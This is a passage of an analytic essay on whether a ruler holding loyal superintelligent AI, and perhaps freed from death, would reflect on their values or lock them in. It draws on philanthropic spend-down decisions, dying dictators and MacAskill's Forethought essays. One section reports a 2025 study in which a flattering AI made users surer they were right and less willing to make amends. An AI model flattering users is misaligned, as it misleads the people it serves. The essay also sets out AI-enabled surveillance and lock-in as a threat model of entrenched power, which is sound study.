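The researchers attribute this to a wish to leave a legacy. If they are right, approaching death makes a ruler care more about what happens afterwards, which is the first condition of the argument from mortality. But that concern could lead a ruler either to fix their views or to leave successors free to choose. The energy executives left fuel for others to use as they saw fit, which is closer to keeping options open. These were also short laboratory exercises that used the same kind of reminder as the studies that failed to replicate, so it would be unwise to rely on them until other laboratories repeat them.

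### Founders who spend it all

Wealthy donors face a smaller version of the ruler's decision, and there are many more cases. A donor can set up a foundation that lasts forever and follows its founding document, but its purpose may become obsolete. When Bryan Mullanphy, a former mayor of St Louis, died in 1851, he left a third of his estate to help poor travellers on their way to settle in the West, but within a few decades there were hardly any such travellers left.

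Julius Rosenwald, who made his fortune at the retailer Sears, Roebuck and helped to build about 5,000 schools for Black children in the American South, thought permanent endowments were a mistake. In 1928 he required his own fund to spend everything within 25 years of his death, and the following year he explained why in the *Atlantic Monthly*. He was confident that later generations would be as humane and capable as his own and could look after their own needs. He also expected trustees to become cautious and bureaucratic if they had a permanent endowment to protect. He died in 1932, and the fund closed in 1948.

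In May 2025 Bill Gates, then 69, announced that his foundation would spend about $200 billion over the next twenty years and close at the end of 2045, instead of twenty years after his death as previously planned. He argued that there were too many urgent problems to hold on to the money. The new date also gives him some chance of overseeing all of the spending. He would be 90 by then, and about one in four American men who reach 69 live to 90, with very rich men doing better than average. Gates acted on his own judgement about the present and left later problems to later people, rather than trying to control the distant future.

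Other founders have chosen to spend all their foundations' money because they distrusted their successors. John M. Olin, an industrialist who funded conservative and free-market scholarship, told his trustees to spend his foundation's money within about a generation of his death, so that people with other views would not gain control of it. He had the Ford Foundation in mind. Henry Ford II resigned from its board in the 1970s, complaining that its staff had little regard for the capitalism that had paid for it. Olin died in 1982 and his foundation closed in 2005.

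Andrew Carnegie made the opposite choice in 1911, at almost 76. He endowed the Carnegie Corporation permanently, but wrote that no wise man would bind trustees forever to particular causes, and gave his own trustees full authority to change course. In the model's terms, he thought s was close to 1. He acted like a ruler who leaves the reflection to a trusted council.

When the Foundation Center surveyed American family foundations in 2008, nearly two-thirds expected to last forever, about one in eight planned to close, and the rest had not decided. Founders of the same age choose differently, mainly because they have different opinions of the people who will come next. That fits the model, in which s matters as much as the ruler's life expectancy. But a donor's choice is much less serious than a ruler's, because other people will still have money to correct it.

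The best evidence of haste comes from the estates of wealthy Americans. In *Bequest and Tax Planning*, Wojciech Kopczuk (2007) compared the tax returns of people who died suddenly with those of people who had been ill first. Estates were 15 to 20% smaller after an illness lasting months or years, and 5 to 10% smaller after one lasting days or weeks. Medical bills were too small to explain the gap. He concluded that people who knew they were dying had rushed to pass on their wealth or shelter it from tax. They could have saved more by doing most of this years earlier, but they preferred to keep control of their money for as long as possible.

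This matches the version of the model in which the ruler can wait for a diagnosis before acting. But Kopczuk's subjects seem to have waited because they liked having the money, and those who died suddenly had not done their planning. A ruler might put off both lock-in and a contingent instruction for the same reason.

### Dying leaders who attract less attention

Hitler and Mao are famous partly because their hurry did so much damage. A leader who grew old without trying to remake the country leaves historians less to explain, so the well-known cases make rulers' haste near death look more common than it is. Researchers also look for remarks about death when they already know that a leader did something drastic. Many other leaders must have made similar remarks and then done nothing drastic.

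Sultan Qaboos of Oman, who had no children and was ill for years, named his preferred heir in a sealed letter. When he died in January 2020, his family opened it and installed his cousin Haitham bin Tariq within a day. This contingent instruction settled who would rule next but did not tell him what to believe.

Ayatollah Khomeini came closer to early lock-in. In March 1989, when he was 86 and in poor health, he dismissed his designated heir, Hossein-Ali Montazeri, who had criticised the mass execution of prisoners. In April he ordered a revision of Iran's constitution and gave a committee two months to finish it. He died in June. The new text, which voters approved in July, forbids any amendment to the state's Islamic character. It also lets a cleric below the highest rank become supreme leader, which allowed Ali Khamenei to hold the post. Khomeini moved quickly near death, against an heir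 he distrusted, to protect a creed he had no wish to reconsider. But the war with Iraq had ended the year before, and the old constitution had practical faults that a younger leader would also have wanted to correct.

A fair test would be to find out when each of the 79 dictators in Kendall-Taylor and Frantz's study of deaths in office learned that they were ill, and to count the purges, constitutional changes and named heirs before and after that date. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found that repression usually rises towards the end of a long reign. This might be because dying rulers hurry to fix their views, but it could also be because an ageing dictator's rivals become bolder.

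There is fair evidence that approaching death makes powerful people think about their successors, and that some of them act on it late and in a hurry. There is little evidence that it makes them lock in their views sooner than they otherwise would, and the best study of leaders' age found that older leaders were more cautious. However, past leaders may have held back because they could do little to make their views last. Mao knew that later generations would judge the revolution for themselves whatever he did. A ruler whose AI systems could prevent that would have a much stronger reason to act before dying.

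## Would a ruler freed from death actually reflect?

If medicine or backup copies let a ruler live for centuries, the ruler no longer needs to lock in their views for fear of dying before they finish reflecting. But the model assumes that a ruler who waits will spend the time reflecting, when they might spend it on other things, such as banquets and monuments.

Suppose a ruler who waits has a chance q of reflecting, and otherwise enacts their original views at the end. The expected gain from reflection then falls from g to qg. With a life expectancy of 1,400 years and the base-case values, the longest worthwhile wait is about 680 years for a ruler who is certain to reflect, 380 for one with an even chance, and 85 for one with a 10% chance. So even an ageless ruler who doubts they will reflect should defer. That changes if long years in power make the ruler worse, and people who write about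 AI disagree about whether that would happen.

### The case that secure power improves people

One writer on AI alignment, or getting AI systems to do what people intend, argued in 2026 that most people wish others more good than harm, and that fear and competition cause much of the harm we blame on power. A king who lost his throne might also lose his life and his family, so he attacked his rivals first. Advisers told rulers what they wanted to hear. In 1959 the party chief of Ryazan promised Khrushchev that he would triple the region's meat production, and he slaughtered so many animals trying to do it that production collapsed afterwards.

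A ruler with loyal superintelligent AI would have nobody to fear, would need nobody's labour and could learn the truth by asking. Making every subject rich would cost them almost nothing. The optimist therefore expects the ruler to become kinder over time. He also thinks a ruler with secure power is unlikely to commit to one creed forever, since that would mean giving up the freedom to change their mind. Over decades or centuries they would talk to an honest AI, hear critics call them a tyrant and a buffoon, and probably ask the AI whether the critics had a point. They could tell the AI to flatter them, but they would remember doing so, which would make it harder than ordinary self-deception. The optimist also doubts that many people could hold a grudge for centuries.

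He puts the chance of a good or very good long-term outcome at 90 to 99%. For the people most likely to gain control, he puts the chance of a truly horrible outcome at 1 to 10%, mainly because the ruler might be an extreme sadist or have almost no empathy, and no amount of safety or information would change that. He also worries that a decent ruler might never correct a huge moral mistake, such as failing to recognise that some AI systems can suffer. He says he is very uncertain and would prefer that nobody build AI that obeys one person. He defends concentrated power only as less dangerous than giving many rivals AI that can invent new weapons.

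His two ranges leave almost no room for a mediocre future. He counts a world locked into traditional values as fairly good if everyone in it is happy. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse start from the view that only a narrow set of futures achieves most of the possible value, so they could judge that same world to have lost most of its value. The disagreement is therefore partly about what counts as a good outcome.

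His account of cruelty also has a gap. A critic who debated him pointed to Leopold II, who treated Belgians well while treating the Congolese horribly, and concluded that abuse depends on how much power the victims have. The optimist replies that Leopold wanted rubber, and a ruler with robots could get it without forced labour. But a ruler can also harm people they have no use for. American settlers mostly wanted Native Americans' land, not their work, and a ruler who could design new creatures might prefer them to us.

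### Why a longer life is a reason to hold on

MacAskill's argument in the Forethought essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* starts with a ruler's selfish motive for staying in power, which grows with the ruler's lifespan. Suppose rivals have a 4% yearly chance of toppling a ruler, and a new surveillance system would cut this to 2%. For a ruler with 13 years to live, the system adds fewer than two years to the expected reign. For one with 1,400 years to live, it adds nearly 24. The second ruler should be willing to spend far more money, or restrict other people's freedom far more, to get it.

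MacAskill sees nothing that would make the ruler listen to critics, though the optimist expects the ruler to do so. He thinks moral progress often depends on people having to justify their views to opponents, which a dictator need never do. He also thinks the kind of person who becomes a global dictator is more likely than average to be sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic. The optimist accepts a milder claim, that powerful people are modestly worse than average.

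A ruler's odds of reaching MacAskill's lock-in escape velocity, where each period in power secures a longer one, can be surprisingly good. Suppose a ruler has a 90% chance of keeping power for ten years, then a 90% chance of keeping it for the next 20, then for the next 40, and so on. They have a 35% chance of lasting ten such stages, or 10,230 years. If the risk of losing power stayed at 10% per decade, their chance of ruling that long would be practically zero. If the risk instead halves with each stage, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, they have about an 81% chance of never losing power.

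A ruler who sincerely wants time to think needs the same security as one who just wants to stay in power, because at a 4% yearly risk of losing power, even an ageless ruler should wait only about 12 years before locking in values. MacAskill notes that some of the infrastructure for keeping power, such as widespread surveillance, would also protect the public from home-made bioweapons. An outsider watching the first century might therefore be unable to tell the two rulers apart.

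He thinks the point of no return can come long before anyone has the technology for lock-in. If the United States were first to build superintelligence, and AI systems then enforced institutions based on its liberal ideas, the people who wrote the 1787 constitution would have helped shape the far future without knowing it.

The optimist's point about freedom also weakens the case for optimism, because a ruler who won't bind themselves to a creed is just as unlikely to accept a term limit, a date for handing over power or a rule that critics must get a hearing. Some people also give up the freedom to change their minds. MacAskill expects that people will one day be able to edit their own beliefs directly, and thinks a zealot might choose unshakeable faith, or a party loyalist unwavering loyalty, to prove their devotion.

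### Advisers who already agree

MacAskill and Moorhouse found that a surprising number of people who read their drafts thought even a global dictator would have a good chance of bringing about a nearly ideal future, by working out what is valuable and then wanting it. They doubt that knowing what is valuable would make the dictator want it. Politicians today pick advisers who share their outlook, and ask them how to act on it rather than whether it is wrong. A ruler could use superintelligent AI the same way, taking a religion or an ideology as a fixed starting point, and sincerely believe that this was reflection.

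Open-ended reflection may also produce advice that nobody wants to follow. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of someone buying a birthday present for their partner. After countless years of ethical study, this person might conclude that their partner's interests matter no more than a stranger's. Few people would cancel the present on hearing this. The advice might also be impossible to explain in time, just as it would be impossible to explain to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BC why online privacy matters. MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect that most people today would find the idea of reflecting on the good confusing, expect it to leave their views unchanged, or find the person they would become unpleasantly alien.

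A ruler could get flattery from an AI without asking for it, simply by keeping the system they enjoy talking to. The optimist thinks the ruler would have to ask, because an AI clever enough to run the world must be able to tell truth from fantasy and so wouldn't flatter by accident. But Myra Cheng and colleagues found in 2025, in experiments with about 1,600 people, that participants who discussed personal conflicts with a flattering AI became surer they were right and less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers as better and were more willing to use it again. This suggests that people can choose flattery without noticing, though these were ordinary people having short conversations, and a ruler who knew about the effect could guard against it.

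### Reflecting first or fixing first

Both sides can be partly right. As an example with made-up rates, suppose that each year a ruler has a 2% chance of beginning serious, open-ended reflection and a 1% chance of doing something that rules it out for good, such as editing their own beliefs or making a creed permanent. Whichever happens first decides the outcome, unless the ruler dies before either.

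| Life expectancy | Reflects first | Fixes views first | Dies first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 years | 19% | 9% | 72% |
| 1,400 years | 65% | 33% | 2% |

Life extension multiplies the chance of reflection and the chance of locking in values by the same factor, about three and a half, so it doesn't change which is more likely. The optimist thinks locking in is rare because it means giving up freedom, and MacAskill thinks reflection is rare because nothing pushes a dictator into it. Both could be right, in which case the ruler might go a very long time without doing either.

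In this example, a ruler with an ordinary lifespan dies with the question still open 72% of the time. That is bad for the ruler if the successor is bad, but it may be good for everyone else, who would otherwise face a one-in-three chance that one person's unexamined views become permanent.

Power can also change a ruler's values without any decision to fix them. Let d be what the future is worth, by the ruler's present standards, if they drift instead of reflecting. For a ruler who is certain to survive, deferring is better than locking in now if

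q > (1 − d) / (1 + g − d).

The rule is the same as for surviving until the reflection ends, with d in place of s. An ageless ruler still has to worry that their values will have changed in three hundred years, much as a mortal ruler worries about a successor. For reflection to beat immediate lock-in, they need a 29% chance of reflecting properly if drift would leave the future worth 0.8, and a 62% chance if drift would leave it worth 0.2. A ruler who expects power to corrupt them therefore has a reason to lock in early even if they will never die, and a reason to commit to hearing critics while they still want to hear them.

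### Does moral change need new people?

MacAskill suggests that moral progress may advance one funeral at a time, as the old saying goes about science, and that it may need new minds whose elders have not pressed their views on them too firmly. Ethicists writing for Scroll.in call social stagnation the one serious ethical objection to extreme life extension. They argue that if people lived very long lives, societies would have to cut birth rates to avoid overpopulation, and generations would replace one another much more slowly.

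One critic of immortality asks whether we would choose for everyone to have become ageless 3,000 years ago, or even 100 years ago. He leans towards no, partly because people with permanent positions might have suppressed ideas that threatened them. Defenders of life extension reply that old people may resist new ideas because their brains are ageing, so treatment would restore their curiosity. That may be partly true, but people become slow to change their moral and political views long before old age, and a treatment for ageing would not stop them defending what they already believe. Young people can reject their elders' opinions without admitting that they themselves were wrong.

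Studies of public opinion offer mixed evidence on whether people revise their views. The sociologist Dawn Baunach found in 2012 that most of the rise in American support for same-sex marriage between 1988 and 2010 came from people changing their minds rather than from younger people replacing older ones. But that may be an unusual case. Kevin Kiley and Stephen Vaisey, who analysed surveys that questioned the same Americans several times, reported in 2020 that on most subjects people's answers varied around a settled view and seldom changed for good.

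A ruler who began a 680-year reflection in 1346 would finish it this year. A European ruler would probably have started out believing in serfdom, inherited rank and the execution of heretics. Europeans have since dropped those beliefs over about 25 generations. Nobody knows whether one person could have dropped them all, even with excellent advice.

If the ruler alone stops ageing, new generations will keep arriving, and the ruler could learn from those who disagree. But MacAskill points out that AI would let people choose the values of the beings they create, including digital ones and perhaps their own children. A ruler whose subjects had all been designed to admire them would face no young critics, even without secret police. For new generations to remain a source of new ideas, the ruler would probably have to ban this kind of design early.

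Moral change has also come from failure. Deng's reforms followed decades in which Mao's policies left people hungry and poor. If AI produced plenty of everything, a mistaken creed might never cause a shortage, and the ruler would lose one of the clearest signs that something was wrong.

### Would a ruler run out of things to want?

One hopeful argument is that a rich enough ruler can be expected to spend nearly everything on others even without becoming wiser, because selfish wants tend to be satisfied sooner than the wish to help others. Suppose someone's enjoyment grows with the logarithm of what they spend on themselves, while the good they see in giving grows in proportion to the gift. If they give away 2% of a $100,000 income, then on an income of $10 billion they would still spend $98,000 on themselves and give away the rest. A ruler of several galaxies would give away even more.

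Today's billionaires don't behave like this. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that they own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and that they give away around $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. Some may be planning to give later. But MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue that selfish wants need not have a limit. A person might value 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or want 2,000 blissful copies of themselves, or want to collect galaxies.

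Even if a ruler's selfish wants are eventually satisfied, the leftover resources go to whichever other want is slowest to satisfy, and that could be spreading a religion. Abundance would then help the ruler spread their creed without giving them any reason to question it. But it would make reflection less threatening, because no conclusion they reached could take away their comforts.

Abundance also allows a compromise. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine two groups with different moral views, one of which builds its ideal society in the Milky Way while the other takes the remaining galaxies. A ruler who held a creed but had doubts about it could make a similar division, living under the creed in the Milky Way and leaving the future of the other galaxies undecided. A ruler who wanted only a good life and a monument would give up almost nothing by agreeing, but one whose creed demanded that everyone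 everywhere obey it would refuse.

### A ruler who never decides

Waiting by itself loses very little of the future's value. One AI researcher has guessed that delaying space settlement by a year would lose about a billionth of that value, so a 680-year delay would lose less than a millionth. The larger loss comes from whatever happens while the ruler is deciding.

MacAskill estimates that minutes or hours of the sun's total energy output would probably be enough to send small, very fast spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to the galaxies beyond. If star systems are easy to defend, whoever arrives first may keep them indefinitely. A ruler who allowed launches without rules would then have unintentionally settled who owns most of the universe. To keep that question open, the ruler would have to ban launches and enforce the ban for as long as the reflection lasted.

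On some questions, a ruler can't stay neutral by waiting. People kill about 200 million chickens a day, so a ruler who is undecided about what we owe to animals and leaves farming alone in the meantime is in practice siding with the farmers. Chickens can't protest, and MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that people could design digital minds that never complain about their servitude. The victims of the worst mistakes may therefore be the least able to press the ruler for an answer. A provisional order pausing such practices would protect them without settling the question.

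Few rulers would manage to keep every option open. MacAskill and Moorhouse say one thing that could prevent a great future is that nobody ever chooses the future and competition shapes it instead. Adelstein told Forethought's podcast that locking in current human values would be a catastrophe on a cosmic scale, but thinks that not steering toward any particular future would be barely better.

Under the predictive definition of lock-in, an undecided ruler may already have locked something in. If the ruler would almost certainly still be undecided in a million years, the interim arrangements count as locked in, even if the ruler calls them temporary. A ruler could prevent this by setting a deadline, after which the decision would pass to a council or to the public. The deadline would have to bind the ruler, so it would be easiest to set at the start, before they got used to having no limits.

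### Evidence that could separate the two views

Nobody has ever held completely secure power, so each side can dismiss the historical record. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz observe that repression usually rises late in long reigns, which seems to favour MacAskill, but the optimist would reply that those dictators were afraid. A better test would compare long reigns by how safe the ruler was, judging by coup attempts, foreign threats and what happened to earlier rulers who fell. If the safest rulers softened with time, that would support the optimist. If they grew harsher or more eccentric, fear would be a poor explanation for the change.

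US Supreme Court justices have secure jobs and no boss, and Lee Epstein and colleagues found in 2007 that nearly every justice since the 1930s had drifted to the left or right while on the court. So people with secure power do change their views. But justices have to hear both sides argue and work with colleagues who write dissents, and MacAskill argues that a dictator wouldn't have to. Heirs to large fortunes might be a closer comparison, because they can avoid anyone who disagrees with them. Researchers could ask them the same moral questions every few years and check whether their views develop more than those of people who have to face criticism.

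The choice of advisers is easier to study. Researchers could give several thousand people two AI advisers for a year, one candid and one agreeable, and record which one they consulted about their own conduct and whether they ever asked for the best case against their views. If most people came to rely on the agreeable one, the optimist's 90% would look too high. His position would be much stronger if many people kept going back to the candid one and changed their behaviour because of it. Senior politicians and company founders would make better subjects than students, since people who seek power may look for different things in an adviser.
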